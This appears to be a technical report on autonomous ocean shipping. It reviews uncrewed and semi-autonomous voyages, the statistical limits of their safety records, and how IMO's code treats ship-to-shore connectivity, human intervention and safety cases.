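The Prism Courage is a 299-metre liquefied natural gas tanker. In May 2022 it left Freeport, on the Gulf of Mexico, passed through the Panama Canal and reached Boryeong in South Korea after 33 days, according to Splash247's *South Korea marks landmark autonomous transoceanic voyage with LNG carrier*. Navigation software from Avikus, a subsidiary of the shipbuilder HD Hyundai, controlled the ship for about half of the 20,000 km voyage.

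K-ERC, a Korean–European research centre, reports that for about the first week the software navigated by day and a crew member took over at night. It then navigated for 16 days, from 16 May to 1 June, with nobody at the controls. Popular Science's *A giant Hyundai cargo ship’s long haul in the Pacific* points out that Avikus didn't specify where the system was in use. But those 16 days fall in the second half of the voyage, so most of the distance covered in that time was probably in the Pacific.

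According to K-ERC, the ship also avoided collisions about 100 times. These were presumably routine changes of course or speed for other vessels, not narrow escapes. If they all happened within the 16 days, the software made about six a day.

Two classification societies, ABS and the Korean Register, monitored the voyage in real time (gCaptain). If the link had failed, they would have lost their view of the trial, but the officers on board could still have kept watch by eye and taken the helm. The voyage therefore provides useful evidence about collision avoidance but little about supervising a ship from shore.

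Avikus has since turned the software into a commercial product. The current version, HiNAS Control, steers and adjusts engine speed to follow a route and avoid collisions (ABS (2025)). HD Hyundai fits an Avikus navigation system to its new ships as standard.

### Leaving the bridge empty in mid-ocean

In June 2026, Avikus and HD Hyundai Heavy Industries agreed with ABS and the shipowner Polaris Shipping on a concept study of the "conditional unmanned bridge" mentioned earlier. The test case is one of Polaris's ore carriers, which can carry 325,000 tonnes and spends much of its time in the open ocean.

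The partners have yet to define the low-risk conditions in which the bridge could be empty. According to MarineLink, Polaris will study how its ships operate and derive numerical limits from real crew operations, including how quickly people respond. Avikus will specify what the navigation system must do, and HD Hyundai will work out the changes to the ship's design. ABS will review the concept independently and look for gaps in current rules and standards. The result will be a technical publication, so the agreement does not itself commit Polaris to sailing with an empty bridge.

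Crew response times determine how early the ship has to sound the alarm. In the earlier head-on example, a 30-degree turn has to take effect 3.9 miles from the other ship. Captains in Wróbel and colleagues' survey took an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation. With the same allowances as before for deciding and turning, the alarm has to sound at about 6.3 miles for a captain who takes that long, and at 9.9 miles for the slowest captain. An empty bridge might therefore be acceptable only while the ship can reliably detect other vessels at 10 miles or more, which would rule it out where small boats are likely.

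With a crew aboard, that alarm travels through the ship's own wiring, so it doesn't depend on a satellite, a ground station or the shore centre's internet connection. If Starlink fails for two and a half hours, an officer can return to the bridge and keep a normal watch until it comes back. Losing the link could be one of the conditions that end unmanned operation.

The crew can also make repairs and connect a tow, and may notice problems that the sensors miss, such as a smell of burning. But they need time to reach the bridge, so the software still has to avoid a boat it first detects a mile ahead.

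A successful unmanned bridge would therefore prove little about a fully crewless ship's link to shore. Avikus expects the unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the IMO's code, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. That is plausible because an unmanned bridge avoids the hardest communication problems.

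### Small craft that crossed without people

The Mayflower Autonomous Ship, a 15-metre research vessel that the non-profit ProMare built with IBM, needed two attempts to cross the Atlantic. It left England on 15 June 2021 and covered 450 nautical miles in three days (The Maritime Executive's *Mayflower Autonomous Vessel's Problems Diagnosed and Repaired*). Then it lost power and speed. The support team examined the fault remotely and concluded that the generator probably had a mechanical problem, according to IBM's *The Mayflower Autonomous Ship Project*. After bringing the ship back to England, the team found a fractured metal coupling between the generator and the exhaust.

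The second attempt began on 27 April 2022. The ship diverted to the Azores after a switch failed, and a team member flew in to make repairs (Press Herald's *Autonomous Mayflower reaches American shores in Canada* (2022)). At the end of May, the circuit that charged the generator's starter batteries developed a fault, and two days later the team had to switch to the backup navigation computer. The Maritime Executive's *Mayflower Autonomous Ship Diverts After Second Mechanical Failure* (2022) reports that ProMare then diverted the ship to Halifax in Canada. It arrived on 5 June, nearly six weeks after leaving England and well short of its intended destination in the United States.

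The link was evidently good enough for the team to diagnose faults and choose a safer port, though a better link could not have repaired a broken coupling. During the 2021 attempt, the link also carried live video, which more than 40,000 people followed on a website.

A US Navy team later sent a smaller vessel across the Atlantic. The solar-powered Lightfish left South Carolina on 30 June 2025 and reached Portugal on 9 September without anyone touching it on the way (Hagen, 2025, *Success at Sea*). Engineers and naval watch centres monitored it through cameras and live telemetry. An officer involved said that people underestimate "just how manned unmanned operations are". At least twice a day, one fleet handed control to another so that people working during the day could supervise the vessel. That comes to about 140 handovers over 71 days, many more than most cargo voyages would need.

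The Lightfish was at sea during both of Starlink's long outages that summer. If it depended on Starlink, its operators probably lost contact with it for more than two hours on 24 July, and the vessel evidently survived. If it used another network, the outage may not have affected it. Hagen does not name the network, so the voyage provides no public evidence of how an autonomous ship handles such a loss of contact.

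More recent missions have gone without an escort. In 2026 a 12-metre T38 Devil Ray, a fast naval craft, spent eight days 400 nautical miles off California under remote supervision. It met swells of more than 2 metres and loitered on one engine for 48 hours to save fuel. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Mission Shows Promise of Autonomous Boats for Pacific Ops* mentions "extended communications constraints" but does not give their length or cause. A 10-metre Saildrone Voyager covered about 3,600 nautical miles in three months for NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency. It passed through the Bering Strait twice and worked beside the Arctic ice edge. Seapower Magazine's *Saildrone Extends Its Operational Reach in the Arctic* (2026) reports that the Voyager kept working in gusts of 30 knots.

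One boat has crossed an ocean without any help from shore. PC13, a 1.2-metre sailing robot from the British company Oshen, travelled 2,926 nautical miles from Gran Canaria to Barbados in 127 days, finishing in September 2026. It was competing in the Microtransat Challenge, whose rules forbid teams to influence a boat's decisions after launch (Mason, 2026, *Autonomous sailing robot completes Atlantic crossing after 127 days*).

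PC13's crossing shows that software can navigate an ocean without an operator, but most attempts have failed. *Först i världen (efter 30 försök)* (Karlsson, 2026) describes the crossing as the first success after 30 attempts. An Oshen boat travelled only 10 km in 20 days in 2023, and another lost its sail about three-quarters of the way across in 2025. Such a failure rate is tolerable for a boat shorter than most people, but a cargo ship could sink a fishing vessel or spill fuel along a coast. A cargo ship also has engines, pumps and fire systems that a sailing robot does not need.

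### Large uncrewed ships

Sea Hunter, a 40-metre US Navy trimaran, made the first well-documented ocean passage by a large vessel without a crew. The contractor Leidos announced in January 2019 that the ship had sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back, more than 8,300 km in all. People from an escort ship boarded it periodically to check its electrical and propulsion systems. The Diplomat's *US Navy’s Anti-Submarine Drone Ship Sailed Autonomously From San Diego to Hawaii* (2019) called it unclear whether the vessel had needed repairs at sea.

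Pressman (2019), in *'A.I., Captain'*, reported that one of Sea Hunter's two engines shut down about 1,500 nautical miles from San Diego. Some of the 14 support staff on the escort ship crossed to Sea Hunter in an inflatable boat and restarted the engine in under an hour. They could board safely only because Leidos had added handrails and a non-slip deck coating to a ship designed to be hard to board.

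Sea Hunter was roughly 740 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor, so without the escort, a tug making 12 knots would have taken about 62 hours to reach it. It still had a working engine and might have reached port by itself. Unlike the Mayflower's broken coupling, the fault was an incorrect software setting, which engineers might have been able to correct over a good satellite link without anyone boarding the ship.

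Sea Hunter sailed more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego after a naval exercise in 2026, according to a Leidos press release reprinted in Seapower Magazine as *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026). The release doesn't say whether anyone was aboard or whether another ship followed. *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling* (Barrett, 2026) reports that a similar vessel, Seahawk, has joined an aircraft carrier's group and that a destroyer refuelled it at sea. This experience is useful, but crewed warships provide nearby help that a lone cargo ship would not have.

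The 55-metre Defiant has no provision for people, so its design is closer to what a crewless cargo ship would need. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent it from Washington State to southern California in September 2025. It covered more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days and later travelled another 1,000 (DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*). On the first passage it followed the American west coast, so it was probably never more than a couple of hundred miles from land.

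DARPA says Defiant is designed to run for up to a year without human intervention. MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026) gives 90 days. Both periods are far longer than the five-day passage. Engineers spent the following winter working to improve the ship's reliability. The new electrical system is meant to diagnose and resolve faults by itself and to let operators start the high-voltage equipment remotely, which used to require a technician.

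Some other long trips stayed too close to land to count as ocean crossings. In 2026, a 100-tonne Chinese vessel travelled 4,206 km from Zhoushan to Sanya and back in 248 hours, navigating by itself 96.57% of the time (闫 (2026), in *Unmanned vessel sets milestone*). Someone or something else had control for the other 8.5 hours or so, but the developer did not explain why. The vessel starts to avoid others within 3.7 km. At its average speed of 9 knots, it would cover that distance and meet an equally fast ship head-on in about six and a half minutes, and a slow shore operator would use five of them. A 2022 trial in Japan's MEGURI2040 project was a hard test of collision avoidance because it went through Tokyo Bay, where 500 ships pass every day, but it did not test mid-ocean communication (Haynes Boone's *Autonomous vessels recent developments*).

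### What operators have not published about their links

| Vessel and year | People aboard or nearby | Published information about the link |
|---|---|---|
| Prism Courage, 2022 | Full crew | Two classification societies monitored it in real time |
| Mayflower, 2021–22 | None aboard | Live video and data; remote diagnosis of faults |
| Lightfish, 2025 | None aboard | Cameras and telemetry; at least two changes of control a day |
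| Devil Ray, 2026 | None aboard, no escort | Remote supervision with unspecified "constraints" |
| Saildrone Voyager, 2026 | None aboard | No details of the link |
| PC13, 2026 | None aboard | No commands allowed from the team |
| Sea Hunter, 2019 | Escort with 14 staff | No details of the link |
| Sea Hunter, 2026 | Not stated | No details of the link |
| Defiant, 2025 | None aboard; escort not stated | No details of the link |

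No operator appears to have published a full connection log for any of these voyages. Such a log would show which networks the vessel used, the data rate and delay in each direction, the share of time without an adequate link, and the longest gap. It would also show how often the vessel switched to a backup and whether the backup worked. Leidos lists "communications failover" among Seahawk's capabilities but does not report how often the ship has needed it.

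Records of what people ashore did are missing too. A company could describe a trip as autonomous whether an operator corrected the course 50 times or not at all. A vessel described as unmanned may also have people aboard. In a 2024 refuelling test, the unmanned vessel Ranger carried observers (DARPA's *Automated fueling-at-sea test completed for unmanned surface vehicle program* (2024)).

Navies have good reasons for secrecy, because an enemy could use a list of frequencies and weak spots. In October 2026 the US Navy would not even tell Vincent which model was sailing with its carrier group (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*), although Leidos had named Seahawk a month earlier. Commercial operators have less reason to withhold how long their outages last.

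Nearly all the known faults on these voyages were mechanical or electrical, which supports the view that repairs are a bigger obstacle than communication. But communication failures may be underreported, because outsiders are unlikely to notice a two-hour loss of contact if the ship carries on, whereas they can see a ship turn back with a broken generator. The Starlink outage that left two dozen Navy vessels drifting off California in August 2025 became public only because Jeans obtained internal documents.

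### What a clean record proves

Suppose that every voyage has the same chance p of a serious failure, and that voyages are independent. The chance that n voyages in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because with any higher failure rate such a lucky run would be even less likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n voyages without a failure, the exact bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 20 voyages, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 voyages without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3% per voyage.

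The large uncrewed ships described above made five long offshore passages, three by Sea Hunter and two by Defiant, with no reported collision or loss. At 95% confidence, that record puts the upper bound on the chance of a collision or loss at 45% per passage. Including both legs of the Chinese vessel's trip lowers the bound to 35%. The true rate is almost certainly below one in three, but seven passages are too few to show that.

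The record is worse if a serious failure means any fault that people had to board the ship to fix. Sea Hunter's engine fault then counts, so the failure rate is at least one in five and its 95% upper bound rises to 66%.

Even when counted by encounters instead of voyages, the Prism Courage's record does not rule out a high collision rate. If the software made 100 avoidance manoeuvres without a collision, the upper bound on collision risk is 3% per manoeuvre, so a ship that makes 100 manoeuvres on each crossing could still expect up to three collisions per crossing. The officers aboard could also have stepped in, so the clean record does not reflect the software alone.

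Leidos reports 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation across its vessels and software. That equals about 58 ten-day crossings, which would give a bound of 5% per crossing. But the total covers more than a decade of development and presumably includes sheltered water, trips with escorts and older versions of the software. Leidos also doesn't define "safe", and the hours may include the voyage on which Sea Hunter's engine stopped.

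All these bounds assume that successes and failures are equally likely to become public. Companies announce successful crossings but may not report a boat that turns back after a day. A fair count has to include every voyage that began and use a definition of failure fixed beforehand.

An operator would need 3,000 voyages without a serious failure to show that such failures happen on no more than one voyage in 1,000. Ten ships, each making 26 two-week passages a year, would take more than 11 years to complete them. A major software update during that time would weaken the evidence from earlier voyages, because it would come from a slightly different system.

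Rare link failures are easy to miss in a short record. If a long network-wide outage affects 4 to 7% of two-week passages, as estimated earlier, then five such passages have a 70 to 82% chance of encountering none. Five successful passages may therefore not show how the ship behaves during one.

Operators can collect that evidence much faster by deliberately cutting the link. A ship with a crew aboard could disconnect from shore twice a day in open water while an officer stands by. If it responded correctly 300 times in a row, the upper bound on the rate of wrong responses would be 1%, and the tests would take about five months at sea. The bound would apply only to the kinds of weather, traffic and failure that the tests covered, so the operator would also have to cut power to the router, feed in false data and disable the backup.

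## The safety case for an unmanned ocean voyage

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of railways, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have used them for decades. A ship's owner cannot make thousands of trial crossings before the first unmanned voyage, so the owner has to argue from the ship's design, its tests and its operating limits that the voyage will be safe enough.

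A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim might be that the ship can safely lose contact with shore for three hours in open water. The evidence might be 300 deliberate disconnections in which the ship responded correctly every time. The argument is the reason that evidence supports the claim, for instance that the tests used the same software as the planned voyage and took place in similar traffic and weather. If all 300 tests took place in calm water, they don't support the claim for a gale.

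### Seven claims for a 14-day passage

Suppose a 200-metre cargo ship sails for 14 days with nobody aboard. On the first and last days it is near a coast, and an operator may have to steer it by video. On the 12 days between, the onboard system navigates and people ashore supervise. The owner's main claim is that this passage is as safe as it would be with a crew, which is the standard in IMO's code. That claim depends on seven smaller ones.

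| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The ship stays in waters and weather it can handle | Traffic records, forecasts, approved alternative routes | A detour into fishing grounds |
| It avoids collisions that leave no time to ask for help | Simulations, trials with an officer on the bridge | Small boats that its sensors miss |
| It recognises when it needs help | Faults that engineers introduce on purpose | Software that is wrong but reports no doubt |
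| Its request and the reply get through in time | Link records from the same route, tests of the backup | A router that both links share |
| The operator gives a good answer in time | Timed exercises with a realistic workload | A storm that affects several ships at once |
| Without a reply, it enters a fallback state and stays safe | Deliberate disconnections, including in rough seas | An engine failure at the same time |
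| Help arrives before the fallback state fails | A towing agreement, a test of emergency power | No tug within reach |

The ship-to-shore link matters directly to the fourth and fifth claims. The ship has to avoid a boat one mile ahead without help from shore, however good the link is, and it has to reach a fallback state when there is no link. A better link can't make up for a weak onboard system, but a ship with a strong onboard system and strong fallback states can tolerate a fairly ordinary link.

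The claims also have to be independent wherever the argument depends on it. A designer might rely on the fallback state to cover a lost link, but write software that waits for the operator's approval before entering that state. Each claim looks reasonable alone, but both fail in an outage because the approval can't reach the ship.

### The status of IMO's code

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code as resolution MSC.595(111) at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. The code covers cargo ships in international trade, but not warships or high-speed craft. IMO also invites governments to apply it to ships under 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable. Most vessels that have crossed oceans without people aboard were naval or very small, so few would have needed to meet the code in full had it existed then.

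A binding version is due to enter into force on 1 January 2032, after adoption in 2030. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's report of the May session. The committee kept the 2030 adoption target but accepted that it might have to revisit it. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), by the classification society DNV, gives 2032 as the earliest date.

Before then, IMO plans an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report how the voluntary code works in practice. The committee agreed to this phase in May, but its working group ran out of time to design it. As of 5 December 2026, the committee has not decided what data to collect, in what format, or where to store it. It should settle these questions at its next session, which runs from 14 to 18 December according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026).

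The IMO has several proposals to consider for the experience-building phase of its autonomous ship code. Japan wants a standard feedback form, South Korea proposes a three-stage programme, and the industry association One Sea wants standardised data and strict deadlines. Shipping Australia's *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience Building Phase EBP Where Real Work Begins* compares the phase to a stress test and argues that it should be more than passive reporting. However, DNV notes that the IMO can adopt the binding code before the phase is complete, so the rules could become law before the evidence for them has been collected.

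Connectivity is one of the unsettled subjects. At its May session, the committee noted a view that the code does not cover connectivity and network governance well enough. The proposed remedy was an analysis of network capacity, with oversight similar to that of the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System (GMDSS), the international system for distress calls. IMO formally recognises individual satellite services for use in GMDSS, including Inmarsat and Iridium. A similar scheme for remote operation could check whether a network can serve many crewless ships at once, which no shipowner can find out alone.

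### From design to certificate

The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, decides whether to approve the ship. The IMO divides the process into five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The steps can overlap, and the owner may have to revise earlier documents as test results come in.

The documents specified in the code contain most of a safety case, although the code doesn't use that term. The concept of operations describes what the ship will do, where, and who or what performs each task. The risk assessment identifies what could go wrong and how the design prevents or limits it. The test reports provide evidence, and a final summary gives the argument that the ship is as safe as a conventional one. Simulation can support this argument but should not replace full-scale tests.

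A ship normally needs a certificate before it can sail, even for sea trials. The flag state can therefore issue a provisional certificate for a limited period and area once the individual systems have passed their tests. The ship should have extra safeguards during these trials, such as a crew that stays aboard while the onboard system navigates and the shore centre practises taking over.

The shore centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. According to DNV, each ship's flag state issues its certificate, so a centre with ten ships under four flags would need ten certificates from four governments. A flag state that approved the centre for one ship may have to review its assumptions when the owner adds a second, since an operator who can handle one emergency may not be able to handle two at once.

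Software updates that could affect compatibility, security or stability require another survey. But the survey mainly helps with updates the owner controls. SpaceX can change the software of the whole Starlink network overnight without asking any shipowner, and a software upgrade reportedly caused the July 2025 outage. The owner can detect such a change only by measuring the link continuously.

### Connectivity without numbers

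Paragraph 17.2.3 of the code's connectivity chapter calls for a connection "adequate to ensure the safe operation" of the ship, taking into account bandwidth, data integrity, reliability, resilience and latency. The chapter sets no minimum data rate, maximum latency or minimum availability. Many requirements in other chapters come with "expected performances", more specific conditions that a ship can meet to show compliance, but the connectivity chapter has none.

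A single minimum data rate for all ships would be hard to choose. A minimum of 4 Mbps would burden ships that never need video, while 50 kbps is enough for monitoring but far too low for remote steering.

The owner still has to choose figures for the connectivity requirements. Paragraph 17.2.8 calls for separate requirements for each voyage phase and mode of operation, and paragraph 17.2.9 calls for continuous monitoring against them. The shore centre's certificate comes with a record that lists the centre's communication equipment and describes the quality of service, including bandwidth, latency, data integrity and reliability. This description needs the flag state's acceptance. For the 14-day passage, the owner might propose the following figures.

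| Requirement | Ocean, onboard system navigating | Near the coast, remote steering possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ship-to-shore rate | 128 kbps | 4 Mbps |
| Shore-to-ship rate | 40 kbps | 40 kbps |
| One-way latency | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Response to a total loss of contact | Fallback state after 3 hours | Onboard system takes over after 2 seconds |
| Rate after any single failure | 128 kbps | 4 Mbps |

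These figures are an example, and another flag state could reasonably ask for more. The description should also state how the owner measures the figures and give the longest gap as well as the average.

The code also treats connectivity as a limit on where the ship may go. Under paragraph 8.3.1.2, the operational envelope should include the geographic area with its coverage and traffic conditions. A framework in an annex suggests listing the areas that require connectivity, the effective coverage, and the bandwidth and latency the ship needs there. Therefore, if a provider loses coverage along part of the route, the ship may be outside its envelope even if nothing on board has failed.

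### Whether a narrowband backup is enough

Under paragraph 17.2.5, a ship should maintain connectivity "at capacity" after a single failure. Under paragraph 17.2.7, it should also rank its data so that the most important messages still get through when capacity decreases. It is not obvious why the ship needs this ranking if a single failure must never reduce capacity.

Under the strict reading mentioned earlier, in which the backup must match the main link, an upgrade that makes a ship safer can also make it non-compliant. A ship with two 4 Mbps links complies, for example. If the owner adds a 100 Mbps link and makes it the main one, the ship no longer complies, because neither 4 Mbps backup matches it.

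"Capacity" makes more sense as the capacity the ship needs in that phase of the voyage, as paragraph 17.2.8 suggests. This reading also gives the ranking of data a clear purpose. The ranking covers double failures, as well as congestion and heavy rain, which can reduce capacity without any equipment failing. Under the ranking, the ship also drops video first when it has to switch to a slower link. However, the code's wording is ambiguous, and a strict flag state could cite its definition of quality of service, which mentions achieving "maximum bandwidth", against this reading.

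On this reading, 128 kbps over L-band is a sufficient backup for the 12 ocean days, but not for the two days near the coast, when the ship would need a second broadband link, such as 5G alongside Starlink. To check the ocean phase, the owner can remove from the safety case every step that needs live video after the main link fails. If the safety case still holds, the L-band backup is enough.

Two fast links that share a router still fail the test, because capacity is only part of it. Designers also have to consider events that affect several systems at once (7.9), such as a fire. Under the fire chapter, a fire in a compartment with no direct link to the ship's control should not cause a loss of control. An owner who puts all the communication equipment in one room needs to show what would happen if that room caught fire.

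It is also unclear what the ship should do after the first failure. If the main terminal breaks on the third day, nobody aboard can fix it, and the ship may have no spare link for the remaining 11 days. A failure of the backup would then cut off the ship. The safety case should specify whether the ship continues on the backup, takes a quieter route or heads for a port where someone can repair the terminal.

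### What it means to intervene "when necessary"

Under paragraph 8.7.3, every ship should have a human master with the means to intervene "when necessary". Flag states could interpret that phrase very differently.

A strict flag state could demand a near-continuous link. Nobody knows in advance when the master will have to intervene, so a master who is out of contact for an hour may lack the means to do so when needed. Other paragraphs support this view. Remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" (8.7.2), and the master should have access to the ship's alerts "at all times" (13.3.9).

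A more permissive flag state could accept gaps in communication, as long as fallback states cover them. Under paragraph 17.2.9, a disconnected ship should enter a fallback state when necessary. Under 12.6.3, it should be able to stay in such a state after a security incident until secure communications return. Its machinery should also tolerate a lost connection (24.2.5). These provisions would make little sense if every gap violated the code.

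Supporters of the strict reading can reply that a rule about lost connections doesn't permit owners to plan them, just as a rule requiring lifeboats doesn't permit ships to sink. This seems right for routine disconnections. An owner who connects for only one hour a day to save money can't easily claim that the master is always able to take over. The argument is less convincing for unplanned outages, because no satellite link works all the time. If every outage broke the rules, no unmanned ship could comply with the code meant to regulate it.

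The underlying disagreement is about who may temporarily replace the master. On a conventional ship, the master may be asleep and need several minutes to reach the bridge, but a qualified officer is already there. On a crewless ship that has lost contact, software takes that officer's place. Whether people accept a three-hour gap in contact or want a better link depends on whether they trust the software to keep a safe watch for that long.

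The code fits best with a middle position, in which a ship may have unplanned gaps in communication if it can safely wait them out, but must have a fallback state for longer ones. The annex's mention of areas "requiring connectivity" suggests that other areas might not require it, so the code may leave some room for planned gaps. Each flag state will have to decide for itself. Its decision could affect a ship's value, because the ship's certificate lapses when it changes flag and the owner must then satisfy the new flag state.

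The two interpretations lead to nearly the same design for a well-equipped ship. If the ship has two links that are each available 99.5% of the time and share a tenth of their failures, it is out of contact for about 11 minutes per passage on average. The disagreement matters more for a ship with a single link or one in the high Arctic.

A continuous link doesn't guarantee effective oversight. Under paragraph 8.7.4, operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take responsibility. A master who gets the alarm 80 seconds before a collision hardly has time to intervene, even with a perfect connection.

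### Classification societies and the British code

Classification societies will probably do much of the checking, because flag states can authorise them to issue the certificates. Their rules could fill some of the gaps IMO has left, but so far they include few numbers for an ocean link.

The clearest communication limits are the latency limits that Bokern and colleagues applied in their harbour trial, 1 second for remote control and 2.5 seconds for video. A geostationary satellite link meets both easily. So does a 128 kbps L-band link in good conditions, although it can't carry useful live video. A safety case therefore also needs a minimum data rate and a maximum gap in the connection. Bureau Veritas gives data rates for audio and video, but these are estimates for calls between ship and shore, not minimums for navigation.

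DNV and ABS take much the same approach as IMO. They start with a description of the operation and a risk assessment, from which the designer derives the requirements for the link. ABS also seems to expect people to remain closely involved. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), an ABS vice president, writes that the industry's focus is moving from fully unmanned ships towards supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operation. That shift makes a dependable link more important, unless the supervisors are on board.

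The British industry code is more specific about what a vessel should do when it loses contact, but it sets no grace time before the vessel cuts its propulsion. Small craft near land and a large ship in mid-ocean need very different grace times, so a single figure would probably do more harm than good.

The owner therefore has to derive the figures for an adequate link from the ship's own tasks and defend them, and can't rely on a table of approved values.

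### Finding out how a lost link could cause harm

The IMO lists several risk assessment methods in a footnote but requires none of them. Two are especially useful for communication failures: System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and EMSA's Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT).

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a collision. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, with orders going one way and information coming back. For each order, they ask how it could be unsafe and what could cause that. An order can be unsafe because it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or in effect for too long or too short a time. The following examples apply the method to the shore link.

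| Problem with the order | How a poor link could cause it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The alarm never reaches the operator, who doesn't order a turn | The ship repeats the alarm and acts by itself if nobody answers |
| Wrong | The operator turns the ship towards a boat because the radar picture is 40 seconds old | The display shows the age of the picture, and the ship warns of the conflict |
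| Badly timed | Two orders arrive in the wrong sequence | Each order has a number and an expiry time |
| In effect too long | The link fails after a hard turn to starboard, before the order to straighten | Rudder orders lapse after two seconds without contact |

Only two of these cases involve a message or connection that is lost entirely. In the others, the link still carries data and every component may be working as designed. A traditional analysis of what happens when each part breaks could easily miss these other cases.

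The safeguards can create new hazards, so the analysts have to examine them too. If the ship refused any order that conflicted with its own radar tracks, a false echo could stop the operator from making a necessary turn. A warning is safer than a refusal, because the code also calls for a way to override the navigation system immediately.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely each problem is, but RBAT helps analysts rank the problems. They start from the ship's functions and identify who or what performs each one, what could go wrong, and how bad the worst outcome would be. They then consider how many effective safeguards remain. This is practical for new software, because engineers can often tell whether two safeguards are independent long before they can estimate either one's failure rate.

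A ship might lose its main link while approaching a group of fishing boats. Its designer might list four safeguards: the backup link, the operator, the onboard collision-avoidance system and a fallback state in which the ship slows down. If both links use the same router, a router failure removes both the backup link and the operator. The fallback state may use the same radar and cameras as the collision-avoidance system, so it offers little extra protection against hitting a boat that those sensors have missed. For that boat, the four safeguards may amount to only one.

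An independent backup link would let the operator act as a safeguard again, provided the operator receives raw radar images and not only the ship's list of targets. The analysis can therefore justify the cost of a second router and some extra data, or show that a third satellite service would add almost nothing.

### How many requests for help go unanswered

Once analysts know how the link could fail the ship, they can estimate how often this might happen. The expected number of unanswered requests on a passage is

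U = λtq

where λ is the number of requests for help per day, t is the length of the passage in days, and q is the chance that the ship has no link when it makes a request. If a ship makes 0.1 requests a day, it makes 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 on a 14-day passage. If the link is down 0.5% of the time, and its outages have nothing to do with the reasons for the requests, then

U = 1.4 × 0.005 = 0.007

or one unanswered request in about 143 passages.

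But the event that makes the ship ask for help may also cut the link. A power failure can stop the engine and the satellite terminal, and a storm can cause both engine trouble and poor reception. If this happens for 10% of requests, then

U = 1.4 × 0.1 = 0.14

or one unanswered request in about seven passages. A fleet of ten ships, each making 26 passages a year, would have about 36 unanswered requests a year instead of two.

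A link whose outages come at random can have the same availability as one whose outages come just when the ship is in trouble. In the second case, requests are about 20 times as frequent during outages as they are on average. An operator can't tell the two cases apart from the availability figure in a satellite contract, especially since the provider doesn't count a power cut on the ship as an outage.

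The two cases also call for different improvements. With independent failures, raising availability from 99.5% to 99.9% cuts unanswered requests by 80%. With the shared causes, it cuts them by only about 3%, because it affects only the few requests that coincide with an unrelated outage. A second link with its own battery, router and antenna position would nearly halve the number of unanswered requests if it kept working in half of the shared-cause events.

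The estimate leaves out boats that the ship never detects, because the ship sends no requests about them. It also leaves out replies that come too late. If operators miss the deadline on 5% of requests, late replies add 0.07 failures per passage, ten times as many as the independent link failures. On the other hand, some unanswered requests do no harm because the ship can wait for the link to return.

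### How good the fallback state has to be

If a ship's request to shore goes unanswered, the ship should enter a safe fallback state. How reliable that state must be depends on how often the ship needs it.

IMO's standard is that an autonomous ship should be as safe as a conventional one, but the code doesn't give an accident rate. Suppose similar crewed ships have one serious accident in 100 years of operation, or one in 2,600 passages. The owner decides that unanswered requests may cause at most a tenth as many, or one in 26,000 passages.

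If failures are independent, 26,000 passages produce 182 unanswered requests, so the fallback state may fail to prevent a serious accident no more than once in 182 uses. With the shared causes, there are 3,640 unanswered requests, and the limit is one failure in 3,640 uses.

The owner would need about 550 tests without a failure to support the first figure with 95% confidence, and about 10,900 to support the second. At two tests a day, the first set would take nine months and the second 15 years. Removing shared causes of failure therefore makes the ship easier to certify as well as safer. The tests would also have to include the harder situations, because a fallback state that works whenever the engine is working might fail during the power cuts that cause the unanswered requests.

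### Evidence for each number

The owner can estimate the request rate by sailing the ship with a crew while the onboard system records each time it would have requested help. If it records ten requests in 100 days, the rate is 0.1 a day, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.18 a day, or 0.7 to 2.6 requests per passage. After 1,000 days and 100 requests, the interval narrows to 0.08–0.12 a day.

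These records probably undercount the requests a crewless ship would make, because an engineer who hears a strange noise and tightens a bolt prevents a later request. The owner should therefore record the crew's repairs too. As a rough comparison, the Mayflower had three reported faults in the 39 days of its second Atlantic attempt, or about 0.08 a day, although one small research vessel is weak evidence about a cargo ship's engine room.

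The 0.5% figure for link outages should come from measurements on the same route with the same equipment, counting any time below the required data rate as an outage. Earlier estimates suggest that 0.5% is plausible for a ship with one terminal: about 0.39% for a broken terminal, 0.04% for long network outages and 0.01% to 0.08% for short gaps. Most of the total depends on an assumed failure rate for the terminal, so repair records from a large fleet would improve the estimate more than another week of speed tests.

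The 10% for shared causes is the hardest number to justify and has the largest effect. Before the ship enters service, engineers can trace the wiring, cooling and data connections to find single faults that would affect both the link and another essential system. They can then test their predictions by switching off each power supply in harbour. These checks show which faults have shared effects, but not how often those faults occur.

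The owner can use operating records to estimate how often the link is down during a request. If it was down for 10 of 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%. At 1.4 requests per passage, collecting 100 requests takes about 71 passages, which would take one ship almost three years or ten ships just over three months. Until then, the owner should use a cautious figure, because assuming without evidence that the failures are independent lowers the estimate twentyfold.

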